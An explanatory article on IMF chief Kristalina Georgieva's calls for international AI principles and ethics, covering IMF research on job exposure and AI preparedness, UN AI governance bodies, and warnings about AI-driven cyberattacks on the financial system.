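# Kristalina Georgieva's calls for international cooperation and rules on AI

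## What the IMF can do about AI, and the research Georgieva relies on

Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, has been managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since October 2019. The IMF, which has 191 member countries, monitors economies, advises governments and lends to countries in financial difficulty. Since January 2024, Georgieva has used the post to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) needs shared international principles and an ethical foundation, and that poorer countries need help to benefit from it.

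As managing director, Georgieva runs the IMF's staff, decides what they work on, and chairs the Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent the member countries. The Board approves loans and appoints the managing director for five-year terms. Georgieva's second term began in October 2024. She can propose a loan or a policy to the Board, but votes only to break a tie.

### The IMF's tools and who controls them

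In surveillance, the IMF reviews each member's economy, usually once a year, and monitors the world economy. Members are required by treaty to take part but do not have to follow the IMF's advice. Lending gives the IMF more leverage because borrowing governments accept conditions, mostly on their budgets, central banks and financial systems. Capacity development is training and technical help that governments request, for example on tax, statistics or bank supervision.

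All of this work can touch on AI. A surveillance report might discuss how a boom in data centres affects a country's electricity supply, and a course for bank supervisors might cover cyberattacks that use AI. But the IMF cannot write or enforce AI rules. It cannot license a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), inspect the company that built it, or fine a government that leaves it unregulated. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) offered advice, capacity building and sometimes money, all "within our core macroeconomic mandate."

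Her influence therefore comes through advice, data, loans and the IMF's ability to bring officials together. A small example is the IMF's November 2024 statistical forum on AI. In *Opening Remarks at the 12th IMF Statistical Forum*, Georgieva (2024) asked participants how to measure AI investment and its effect on productivity, and whether existing statistical standards still suited an economy full of AI. Such questions can change what governments measure, but they don't oblige AI developers to do anything.

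Members could in principle give the IMF more authority, but making it a regulator of AI would require amending its founding treaty, which takes 85 percent of the votes. The United States, where much of the leading AI industry is based, has about 16.5 percent and could block an amendment alone. Votes depend mostly on a member's quota, a financial commitment that roughly reflects its size in the world economy. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up only about 5.5 percent of the total. The United States has the largest quota, while Japan and China have about 6 percent of the votes each. Changing the quotas also takes 85 percent, but most decisions need only a simple majority of the votes cast, which no country has alone.

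### How IMF staff counted the exposed jobs

Georgieva's best-known figures on AI come from *Gen-AI*, a paper that Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues at the IMF published in January 2024. It uses employment data from 142 countries to estimate how many people work in occupations "exposed" to AI. Its measure of exposure comes from three economists, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who matched 10 applications of AI against 52 human abilities and weighted each ability by how much a given job depends on it. A job scores higher the more its abilities overlap with those applications, but a high score doesn't show whether the worker gains or loses.

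To separate those two outcomes, Cazzaniga and colleagues added a second measure, complementarity, which reflects how likely a society is to keep a human in charge of the work. Judges and clerks both score high on exposure, because AI handles text well. Few societies would let software decide a court case unsupervised, so AI would probably make judges more productive. Clerks have much less of that protection. The paper also combines the two measures into one number:

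adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

Here θ is an occupation's complementarity and θ_min is the lowest value of any occupation. The formula reduces exposure more for jobs with higher complementarity. Much of θ is based on judgement, because the economists who built it decided case by case which working conditions would make people insist on a human.

The table shows the resulting shares of employment. "May gain" means high exposure with high complementarity, and "at risk" means high exposure with low complementarity.

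| Country group | Exposed | May gain | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

Almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Georgieva (2024), in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, presented these figures to a general audience in the same month and added that roughly half the exposed jobs in advanced economies may benefit. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, instead focused on the jobs in the last column and described them as ones AI could endanger. Giovanni Melina co-wrote the staff paper, and both readings are fair to it, but someone who read only one would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

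The 40 percent figure is also easy to misread because it comes from ranking occupations against each other. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation, so about 40 percent of workers hold jobs in the more exposed half of occupations. If AI became better at every job by the same amount, the share would not change. Georgieva was still citing "roughly 40 percent" in October 2026, after nearly three years of rapid progress in AI, but the figure does not measure how much that progress has changed.

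Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere and that those tasks don't change, which makes the results more useful for the short and medium term. They also leave out trade between countries. The paper is a staff discussion note, so it presents its authors' views and not necessarily those of the IMF's management or Board.

Georgieva's warning that AI will probably worsen inequality within countries in most scenarios rests on the same paper's model, which draws on British data. In the scenario where AI does little to raise demand for the workers it complements, output grows by almost 10 percent and wage inequality falls, because high earners lose the most work to AI. If AI raises that demand strongly, low earners lose 2 percent of their total income and high earners gain almost 8 percent. If productivity also rises a lot,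 output grows by 16 percent and everyone gains, from 2 percent for low earners to almost 14 percent for high earners. Wealth inequality rises in every case, because AI raises the return on capital and richer people own most capital. The model holds tax and redistribution policy fixed, so a government that changed either could get a different result.

### Why low exposure does not protect poor countries

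Only 26 percent of jobs in low-income countries are exposed to AI, but more than two of these are at risk for every one that may gain, compared with about 1.2 in advanced economies. AI hardly affects the farming and manual work that many people in low-income countries do, so it neither displaces them nor makes them more productive.

Even the 8 percent of jobs that may gain will do so only if workers have electricity, an internet connection and the skills to use the technology, none of which the exposure measure includes. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) reports that 81 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within reach of mobile broadband but only 30 percent use the internet.

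Poor countries can also lose ground because of changes elsewhere. For example, Cazzaniga and colleagues write that companies may move call-centre work from emerging markets back to advanced economies if AI can answer the phones. They add that investment may also move there because of the higher profits of firms that use AI. They consider these effects highly uncertain, and they also see ways that AI could help poorer countries. Low-income countries adopted mobile phones very fast, and where trained doctors are scarce, people may welcome AI-supported medical consultations more than people in rich countries would.

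*Unlocking the Potential*, a later IMF paper by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), estimates how much AI could add to sub-Saharan Africa's economy. The possible gain is about 4 percent over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). At current levels of preparedness, the estimate is just 0.2 percent of GDP, IMF researchers wrote in IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026). These are projections, but the gap between them makes a better case for helping poorer countries than the exposure figures do, because it shows that most of the possible gain depends on power lines, networks and schooling.

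### The AI Preparedness Index

To compare how ready countries are, IMF staff built the AI Preparedness Index, which first appeared in the January 2024 paper. It covered 125 countries then, and has covered 174 economies since the IMF put it on a public dashboard in June 2024. The method note, IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, lists the indicators in four areas:

- Digital infrastructure: internet and phone subscriptions, the cost of access, secure servers, postal reliability, mobile payments and online public services.
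- Human capital and labour market policies: schooling, education spending, digital skills, science graduates, wage flexibility, job mobility, retraining and social protection.
- Innovation and economic integration: research spending, readiness for frontier technology, credit to the private sector, tariffs and other trade barriers, and free movement of capital and people.
- Regulation and ethics: how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models, government effectiveness, and "voice and accountability", a measure of citizens' political freedoms.

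The IMF converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest). If the least connected country had 10 internet users per 100 people and the most connected had 100, a country with 55 would score 0.5. It then averages the indicators within each area and averages the four area scores with equal weight.

Advanced economies average 0.68 on the index, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, according to both Vota and News Ghana's *Africa’s AI Preparedness Gap Is a Global Issue, Not Just African*. These scores are for 2023. No later edition appears to have replaced them, and a World Bank blog post that discusses a 2025 study of the index also uses the 2023 data.

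Singapore has the highest score, 0.80, and Bangladesh has 0.38, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. The January 2024 paper counts Bangladesh as a low-income country, along with Vietnam, Kenya and Nigeria, and Bangladesh's score is above that group's average. If Bangladesh spent heavily on networks and raised its digital infrastructure score by 0.4, about the gap between the two countries' totals, its own total would rise by only 0.1, because that area makes up a quarter of the index. The new total, 0.48, would be just above the average for emerging markets. To catch up, Bangladesh would need progress in all four areas, and skills and institutions usually change slowly.

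Despite the equal weights, Cazzaniga and colleagues advise countries that lack infrastructure and skills, which they call "foundational", to invest in those first and turn to innovation and legal frameworks afterwards. They support this order with correlations. In low-income countries, infrastructure and skills go along with a larger digital sector, while in advanced economies regulation does. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a large digital sector may itself bring better networks and laws. Georgieva followed the same order in January 2024, when she asked advanced economies to develop "robust regulatory frameworks" and poorer ones to build infrastructure and a digitally competent workforce.

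Ratios between scores mean little, because zero on any indicator marks the lowest country in the sample, not the absence of the thing measured. Georgieva said in October 2026 that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure" than low-income countries, but that figure would change if the weakest country dropped out of the sample. The IMF warns that several indicators record people's perceptions and that the index should not be used to rank countries, though Georgieva's January 2024 essay named the top three. Vota adds that a national score hides the gap between city and countryside and leaves out whether AI systems work in local languages.

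Georgieva said in October 2025 that the gap in readiness between advanced economies and low-income countries was growing, according to Reuters' *IMF chief says world lacks ethical, regulatory base* (2025). She may well be right, but the published index has only one year of data, so it cannot confirm a trend.

### What the regulation and ethics score measures

None of the indicators under regulation and ethics covers rules about AI. The January 2024 essay described this area as covering "the adaptability to digital business models of a country's legal framework" and governance strong enough to enforce the law. The fuller method note adds voice and accountability, but nothing on testing frontier models, reporting incidents or liability for harm. All the data in this area come from surveys of perceptions, so passing a strict AI safety law would raise a country's score only if the people surveyed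 then thought better of its government or its digital business law.

Some readers credit the index with findings it doesn't contain. Vota, writing about the regulation area, reports that 48 percent of countries scored zero on national AI policies and 49 percent lack ethical guidelines for AI. The IMF's indicators include neither item, so the figures must come from somewhere else. Georgieva's repeated claim that the world falls shortest on regulation and ethics has the same problem. It may be true of AI rules, but an index of digital business law and government effectiveness is weak evidence for it.

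In the staff paper's closing pages, Cazzaniga and colleagues argue directly for international rules, without using the index. They reason that AI's ethical and data security problems are harder for any one country to handle because AI crosses borders, and that countries differ in their capacity to deal with these problems. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that 28 countries and the European Union signed at a British summit in November 2023, and conclude that the world needs "harmonized global principles and local legislation."

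## 2024 and 2025: from global principles to a platform led by the United Nations

In February 2024, IMF staff took the January paper's call for harmonised principles to the G20, a forum of large economies. In the *G-20 Surveillance Note* (2024), written for the finance ministers' meeting in São Paulo, they asked G20 leaders to cooperate on using AI responsibly, partly by improving regulation at home and partly by "harmonizing global principles." The request takes up one sentence in the last of 16 paragraphs, most of them about inflation, debt and trade. The staff did not say what the principles should contain or who should write them.

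The staff worried most that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, which was closing only slowly. They estimated that emerging and developing economies would need 130 years to halve the gap in income per person with advanced economies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the figure was about 80 years. They also mentioned risks to privacy, competition and intellectual property, which are easier to connect to regulation.

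Georgieva was more cautious that week than the headline of a Reuters report, *IMF urges G20 cooperation on climate, global AI principles* (Shalal, 2024), suggests. In *How the G20 Can Build on the World Economy's Recent Resilience*, Georgieva (2024) listed AI with trade, debt and climate change among the subjects on which countries should cooperate. In her remarks to the ministers, she recommended the AI Preparedness Index and warned that AI could increase inequality "if it's not handled right," but she did not ask for rules.

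### The Cambridge lecture

She did so two weeks later, on 14 March 2024, in a lecture at King's College, Cambridge. The lecture, published by the IMF as *The Economic Possibilities For My Grandchildren* (2024), adapts its title from a 1930 essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted that living standards could rise eightfold in a century. Georgieva presented two IMF scenarios for the next hundred years. In one, the world economy triples, growing about 1.1 percent a year, and living standards double. In the other, the economy grows 13-fold, or about 2.6 percent a year, and living standards rise ninefold. She argued that the world could not reach the better outcome without a fairer economy, and that AI might help or hinder.

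Georgieva said AI could raise productivity in developing countries, make up for some of their shortfall in education and health, and help their incomes catch up. To benefit, these countries would have to start investing in digital infrastructure and retraining, and set up "regulatory and ethical foundations" for AI. She also called for "global principles for the responsible use of AI—guardrails" to reduce the risks and open up the opportunities to everyone.

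The lecture makes a better case for national preparation than for global principles. Governments can lay cables and retrain workers without an international agreement. Such an agreement matters more for harms that cross borders, such as deepfakes and disinformation, but Georgieva mentioned those only briefly.

She ended by saying that international cooperation in general should give emerging and developing countries more of a voice, listen to communities and social organisations, and produce concrete results. She did not apply these ideas to AI, but they would imply that poorer countries should help write any global principles instead of receiving them from the countries that build the technology.

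Georgieva included the IMF among the institutions that need updating. Its members had agreed to give sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on the Executive Board and to raise quotas by 50 percent. The seat gives the region another voice in the Board's discussions but no more votes. Because every quota rises by the same proportion, each country's share stays the same. Staff were also working on a new formula for the shares.

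### Her remarks at UN meetings

Georgieva said little about global principles for the rest of 2024. At the G20 finance meeting in Rio de Janeiro in July, she told ministers that AI "may also test operational resilience and cyber risk management," according to an IMF statement (2024). Her remark concerned whether financial firms could keep running through failures and attacks, which is a matter for bank supervisors.

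In September 2024, Georgieva spoke at the United Nations (UN) Summit of the Future, in a session on reforming global governance that Digital Watch's *(Interactive Dialogue 1) Summit of the Future* (2024) dates to 22 September. Her speech, as published in the IMF's *Managing Director’s Remarks*, did not repeat the Cambridge proposal and mentioned AI only as a possible source of growth, worth up to 0.8 percentage points. At the same summit, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

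She also joined a discussion of AI held alongside the General Assembly that week. GZERO Media's *Live from the United Nations* quotes her on what the IMF gives developing economies besides money. Her deputy gave the IMF's keynote speech at a major UN conference on development finance in Seville in June 2025 (Clarke, 2025, *Fourth Financing for Development (FfD4) Conference Opening Session*). No published speech from 2024 or 2025 appears to show Georgieva calling for common AI rules at a UN meeting.

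### October 2025: "ring the alarm bells"

On 13 October 2025, the first day of the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Washington, Georgieva told civil society groups, "Where the world is falling shortest is on regulation and ethics" (Shalal, 2025, *IMF’s Georgieva says countries lack regulatory, ethical foundation for AI*).

Georgieva asked the groups to "ring the alarm bells" in their countries "that staying still is falling behind," so she was at least as worried that countries would miss out on AI as that they would fail to control it. The article opens with the lack of regulation and only the "alarm bells" part of her sentence, which makes it sound as if she wanted the groups to warn people about unregulated AI.

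In the same remarks, Georgieva mentioned the AI Preparedness Index, which has no indicators on AI rules and only scores countries relative to each other. If every country had poor rules, the best of them would still score 1. The average scores for regulation and infrastructure therefore do not show which is further from what the world needs.

Better evidence for her claim comes from a UN scientific panel, which warned in July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (UN, 2026). But the warning is a judgement about the safeguards themselves, and Georgieva could not have cited it in 2025.

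She also gave little sign that week of how countries should fill the gap. In her main speech, the IMF's *Resilience in a World of Uncertainty* (2025), she called for "regulatory housecleaning to unleash private enterprise" and for better preparation for AI. A government can remove outdated business rules while writing new ones for AI, but she did not ask for new AI rules. *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (Gundani, 2025) reports that she warned of greater inequality and volatility without coherent rules and global cooperation. The prepared text contains no such warning, though she may have departed from it.

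Georgieva did offer the IMF's help as "a transmission line for global best practice," with a focus on AI's effects on the wider economy. This help amounts to advice, which the IMF can already give.

### Why she puts electricity and schooling first

Georgieva's advice to poorer countries begins with infrastructure rather than regulation. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025) records her telling reporters on 17 October that their first task was to remove the technical obstacles, which were a lack of electricity and internet access. Gundani quotes her as saying that people without these services "cannot be part of the AI revolution." She pointed to the World Bank's goal of bringing electricity to 300 million of the 600 million Africans who lack it. Her next priority was education. She said that even a country with no data centres could benefit from AI if its people had the skills to use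 it.

The reasoning is that a company in Malawi can use a model running on computers in Europe, but it needs electricity, an internet connection and capable staff at home. Spending on these also carries less risk than spending on AI itself, because power lines and schools are useful even if AI disappoints.

However, poor countries could follow Georgieva's advice, become richer as a result, and still fall further behind. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the difference but probably not eliminate it.

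Her order of priorities also leaves a gap in the meantime, because people who are already online can use foreign AI systems even if their government has no AI rules. A government with few specialists could adopt shared international principles instead of writing its own. This may be the best way to reconcile her worry about regulation with her advice to start elsewhere, though she did not make the argument herself.

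On cost, Georgieva advised African governments to collect at least 15 percent of GDP in taxes to pay for services and support growth. Meanwhile, the IMF was urging governments to reduce their debts. In *The Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda* (2025), Georgieva wrote that countries "must move decisively with sustained fiscal adjustments," which in practice means spending less or taxing more.

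Critics doubt that the IMF's budget advice serves poorer people. *The IMF is ideologically committed to neoliberalism* (2025), published by Bond, a British network of development charities, draws on an analysis of 998 IMF country reports from 2011 to 2025. It contrasts the IMF's economic advice with its statements about inequality, and notes that the advice is very influential. The criticism is about economic policy in general, but it matters for AI because governments pay for much of the schooling and infrastructure that Georgieva wants to come first.

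The IMF's stated policy, set out in Georgieva's 2025 agenda, is that budget adjustments should protect essential investment and social spending, and shift money towards infrastructure and skills. In São Paulo, she had also described a minimum level of social spending in IMF lending programmes, meant to protect education and health. She did not mention electricity or internet networks as part of that minimum, so a government under pressure to cut might find them easier to postpone than teachers' pay.

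### Shanmugaratnam's climate-panel model

Two days after Georgieva met the civil society groups, Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, gave a lecture at IMF headquarters. In *An Era of Possibility*, Shanmugaratnam (2025) called for "the equivalent of the IPCC on climate change" for AI. The IPCC (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) is a UN body that assesses published research for governments but does not set their policies. Its counterpart would be an independent group of scientists who followed AI and advised governments on its opportunities and risks.

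He was more concerned with safety than Georgieva was. The risks he cited included AI-powered hacking, bioweapons designed with AI, and autonomous warfare without agreed rules. He argued against waiting for proof of which risks were real: "If we wait to find out, it will be too late." Since no state could contain these risks alone, he wanted coalitions of countries to start working on them before the whole world agreed. He thought the United States and China could find common interests even as rivals, for example in comparable oversight standards for AI in hospitals and transport.

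Both leaders thought, as Gundani says, that countries need capable institutions to manage AI. But Georgieva's advice that week was mostly about helping countries use AI, while Shanmugaratnam wanted an international source of evidence about its dangers. His proposal was also further along. The UN had already agreed to create a panel of 40 scientists, as he noted, although it had not yet appointed them.

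### Johannesburg: a platform led by the UN

Georgieva made her most specific institutional proposal at the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025, when she urged support for a common platform for ethics and regulation, led by the UN (Georgieva, 2025, *MD Statement G20 Leaders' Summit*). At Cambridge she had asked for principles without saying who should develop them.

The choice of the UN fits her earlier wish to give developing countries more of a voice. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whereas votes in the IMF depend mostly on economic size. But she did not say whether the platform's rules would bind anyone or what would happen to a company that ignored them. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, boycotted the summit.

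Her second request was to help developing countries keep up, so that AI would become "a force of prosperity for all." Her third was for taxes that encourage innovation without favouring machines over people. Suppose a company can have a task done by a worker for $50,000 a year or by software for $55,000. A 20 percent payroll tax would raise the cost of the worker to $60,000, giving the company a reason to buy the software even though the software uses more resources. A government could remove that distortion by taxing labour less or by ending tax breaks for equipment and software.

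Governments could act on the tax proposal without an international agreement, and the IMF has the most to offer there because tax advice is a large part of its ordinary work. The platform would depend on many governments and on the United Nations, which Georgieva does not run.

She supported these requests with a generous estimate of AI's effect on growth. "AI can deliver almost 1 percent additional economic growth," she told the leaders in Johannesburg. Five weeks earlier, in her Washington speech, she had given a range of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year, so the new figure rounded up the top of that range and left out the lower estimates.

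### What the UN has built

Some of what Georgieva asked for was already under way. In August 2025, the General Assembly approved the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, spoke at the Dialogue's launch on 25 September, two months before Johannesburg (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). Georgieva's proposal can therefore be read as an endorsement of these bodies or a request for something stronger.

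The Panel resembles the one Shanmugaratnam described. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies, and first met in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that such a body's assessments must take account of political realities, as governments want, but will lose credibility if governments influence them.

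On 1 July 2026, the Panel released a preliminary report covering seven areas, including security, human rights and the economy. It plans a full report for 2027. According to the UN, the Panel's members warned, like Shanmugaratnam, that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI's risks is clear. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

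Governments discussed these findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities, according to IISD (2026). But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power to regulate. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned," and to hold open discussions about governing AI.

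The IMF has no evident formal role in either body. Guterres's office, the ITU, the UN's digital technology office and its education and culture agency, UNESCO, provide the Dialogue's secretariat, according to a UN notice (2026). IMF research could still inform the Panel's work on the economy.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the UN's universal membership as both its main advantage and its main difficulty. All countries take part on formally equal terms, which gives the process legitimacy, but so many governments struggle to agree on anything substantial. The Dialogue's first co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, acknowledged in September 2026 that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance."

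The United States is wary of this direction. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that month that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His position is compatible with sharing evidence and experience, but much less so with the common regulation that Georgieva proposed.

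The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs must also lead negotiations towards "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. Governments will consider the results when they review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. If the negotiations succeed, governments will have agreed on which problems to address first but will still have to write the rules.

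## January to June 2026: the New Delhi summit and the warnings about cyberattacks on finance

In July 2024, Georgieva told G20 ministers in passing that AI might test how well financial firms cope with failures and cyberattacks. By mid-2026, this risk had become her most urgent reason for wanting countries to cooperate on AI.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Georgieva warned that an AI "tsunami" would hit young people and entry-level work (Bove, 2026, *‘Wake up, AI is for real.’*). She used the same image in February and cited the IMF's figure that 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI.

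### New Delhi: an ethical foundation

On 20 February 2026, Georgieva spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, and Johanna Hill, a deputy director-general of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, moderated. Georgieva sounds more hopeful in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) than she did in Davos. She said countries that moved quickly on digital infrastructure, skills and adoption could do twice as well as those that didn't, and she wanted India to share its experience with other developing countries.

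Georgieva named three risks: AI could make the world less fair, displace workers with no plan in place to help them, and threaten financial stability. She raised the last risk in a single question, "Could AI get loose and create havoc on financial markets?"

Georgieva cited new IMF research on the United States, where one job in 10 already requires additional skills and pays better for them. People in those jobs spend more on restaurants and entertainment, which creates low-skilled work, so each AI job is associated with 1.3 jobs in total. But jobs between these two groups pay relatively less, and the jobs that disappear tend to be entry-level. Georgieva wanted schools to teach people how to learn, and governments to support places where many jobs change at once. She feared a repeat of globalisation, which made the world richer but devastated some communities. In June she admitted on a Bloomberg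 podcast that the IMF had failed to foresee the backlash, according to The Vibes' *IMF chief warns world must adapt to era of constant crises* (2026).

At the end of the panel, Cuéllar asked the panellists to imagine that AI had turned out well 15 years later and to name what had mattered most. Georgieva chose "the ethical foundation of AI", which she said would decide whether AI became a force for good or evil. She thought the world had done much more on the technical side than on the ethical side. She also wanted guardrails against misuse that would not restrict innovation.

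Few people would object to that, but it gives little guidance on the hard cases, where a protection does restrict innovation or the same ability can do both good and harm. Georgieva did not say how to decide those cases, or who should.

### Whether AI needs a new global agency

Cuéllar argued against creating a new body. He recalled that in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, people talked about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. "We don't talk about that anymore," he said, and he saw this as a mature recognition that existing institutions could deal with the new problems.

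Hill partly agreed. She wanted people to appreciate what the trading system already delivers and to focus on the areas that still need work. She also said the system could not manage the transition alone and would need help from other international organisations, national authorities and companies.

Teo accepted that AI needs some rules but thought it "unrealistic" to expect them to prevent social inequality. In her view, help with housing, health care, education and changing jobs would do more. In the transcript, neither Teo nor Georgieva takes a position on a new agency, although Digital Watch wrote in its summary that the whole panel preferred existing institutions. Georgieva did not mention the UN-led platform she had asked for three months earlier.

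Cuéllar's case is strongest for AI's effects on trade, jobs and finance, where the WTO and the IMF already have members, staff and data. It is weaker for frontier models, because neither organisation can inspect them. The idea he thought people had dropped soon came back. *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) and Georgieva's predecessor at the IMF, called for AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

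### April 2026: Mythos and the CBS interview

On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. In Anthropic's own tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An IMF staff note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, stresses that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so rules limited to specialised hacking tools would not have covered it.

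Mythos was the kind of hard case that Georgieva had left open in New Delhi. A bank can use such a model to find and repair its own weaknesses, but a criminal can also use it to find them first. Anthropic responded by giving selected partners access for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing.

The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the model. A few days later, on 12 April, Margaret Brennan of CBS asked Georgieva whether she was concerned too. Georgieva said she was and that she wanted more attention to "the guardrails that are necessary to protect financial stability". This time she meant financial protections, not ethical principles. When Brennan remarked that the guardrails didn't really exist, Georgieva replied that the world lacked the ability to protect the international monetary system "against massive cyber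 risks", according to CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026). She added that "time is not our friend on this one."

Her answer is too bleak if taken literally. The European Union (EU), for example, has had binding rules on the digital resilience of financial firms since January 2025. Adrian and colleagues describe the problem more precisely, saying that existing frameworks remain relevant but were not designed for AI that could search many systems for weaknesses at machine speed.

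Georgieva also had a stronger basis for speaking about cybersecurity. The IMF has no particular authority on the ethics of AI, but financial stability is among its main responsibilities, and it already covers cyber risk in its reviews of countries' financial sectors and its training for supervisors. "We have a responsibility at the Fund," she told CBS, describing it as working with members towards a common understanding of the risks and how to manage them. The IMF can carry out this modest role without new powers.

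The IMF and World Bank spring meetings opened in Washington the next day. Concern about the new models dominated the week's discussions among ministers, central bankers and regulators, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

### How an attack in one place could spread

Suppose that banks in several countries use the same company to process their payments, and an attack puts that company out of action.

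1. Payments stop at all of these banks on the same day, including the ones whose own security is excellent.
2. Businesses waiting for money cannot pay their suppliers or staff, and banks that expected incoming payments run short of cash.
3. Customers and lenders cannot tell which banks have suffered damage, or how much. Some withdraw their money or refuse to lend, even to banks that are sound.
4. Banks that need cash sell bonds and other assets in a hurry. Prices fall, and investors lose money in countries where no bank used the company.

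The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, published on 7 May 2026, is the analysis behind Georgieva's warnings. It lists the same effects: disrupted payments, shortages of cash, lost confidence and forced sales. It adds that finance shares its digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services, so these problems might start outside the banks.

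None of these steps requires AI, but AI makes the first one more likely. It reduces the time and cost of finding a weakness in widely used software, and attackers can exploit a weakness faster than thousands of institutions can repair it. Adrian and colleagues therefore worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones happening faster and in many places at once. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders now take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they enter to another, leaving defenders little time to respond. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, and its figure does not isolate the effect of AI.

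Past incidents only partly support the full chain. In April 2024, the IMF wrote that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). The closest precedents in the staff note are technical failures: a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system and a February 2025 outage of the euro area's. Both showed that a breakdown in payments can disturb important markets, though neither caused a crisis.

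The May post also gives reasons for calm. Few people then had access to the most capable models, and closed, specialised banking software is harder to target than open-source code. Defenders can also use AI to detect intrusions and to remove flaws before a program is released. But the IMF expected the first two protections to erode quickly as more developers trained such models and some models leaked.

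A country cannot solve this just by defending its own banks. The shared supplier may be abroad, beyond the reach of its regulators, and losses can still spread to it through foreign banks and falling prices. Banks also tend to spend too little on security, because each pays the whole cost of its own but others bear part of the loss if it fails. Adrian and colleagues use this reasoning to justify public intervention within a country. It also applies between countries, and gives rich governments a selfish reason to pay for some of the defences of poorer ones.

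This is a better argument for international cooperation than any Georgieva had previously made about AI, because it rests on a harm that crosses borders and an account of how it does so. But it most directly supports cooperation between financial supervisors through sharing information about attacks, rehearsing together and overseeing common suppliers. Governments could do all of that without agreeing on the ethics of AI. Adrian and colleagues, writing as staff and not for Georgieva or the Board, go further and ask for coordinated safety evaluations of AI systems, since the governance of frontier models is still "largely voluntary and developer-led".

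### Brussels: cooperation and money for repairs

In June, Georgieva presented the IMF's annual review of the euro area in Brussels. She told journalists there that Mythos was "just the beginning" and that, in the wrong hands, the ability to find weaknesses so fast "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to Stan (2026), in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

She asked for cooperation between rich and poor countries, and between governments and companies. She argued that rich countries would have to help poorer ones protect themselves because attackers would exploit any big weakness. She noted that no world cybersecurity organisation exists and found it "hard to imagine" one in the current geopolitical environment. Cuéllar had presented the lack of a new agency as a sign of maturity, but Georgieva, at least in cybersecurity, saw it as a limit imposed by politics.

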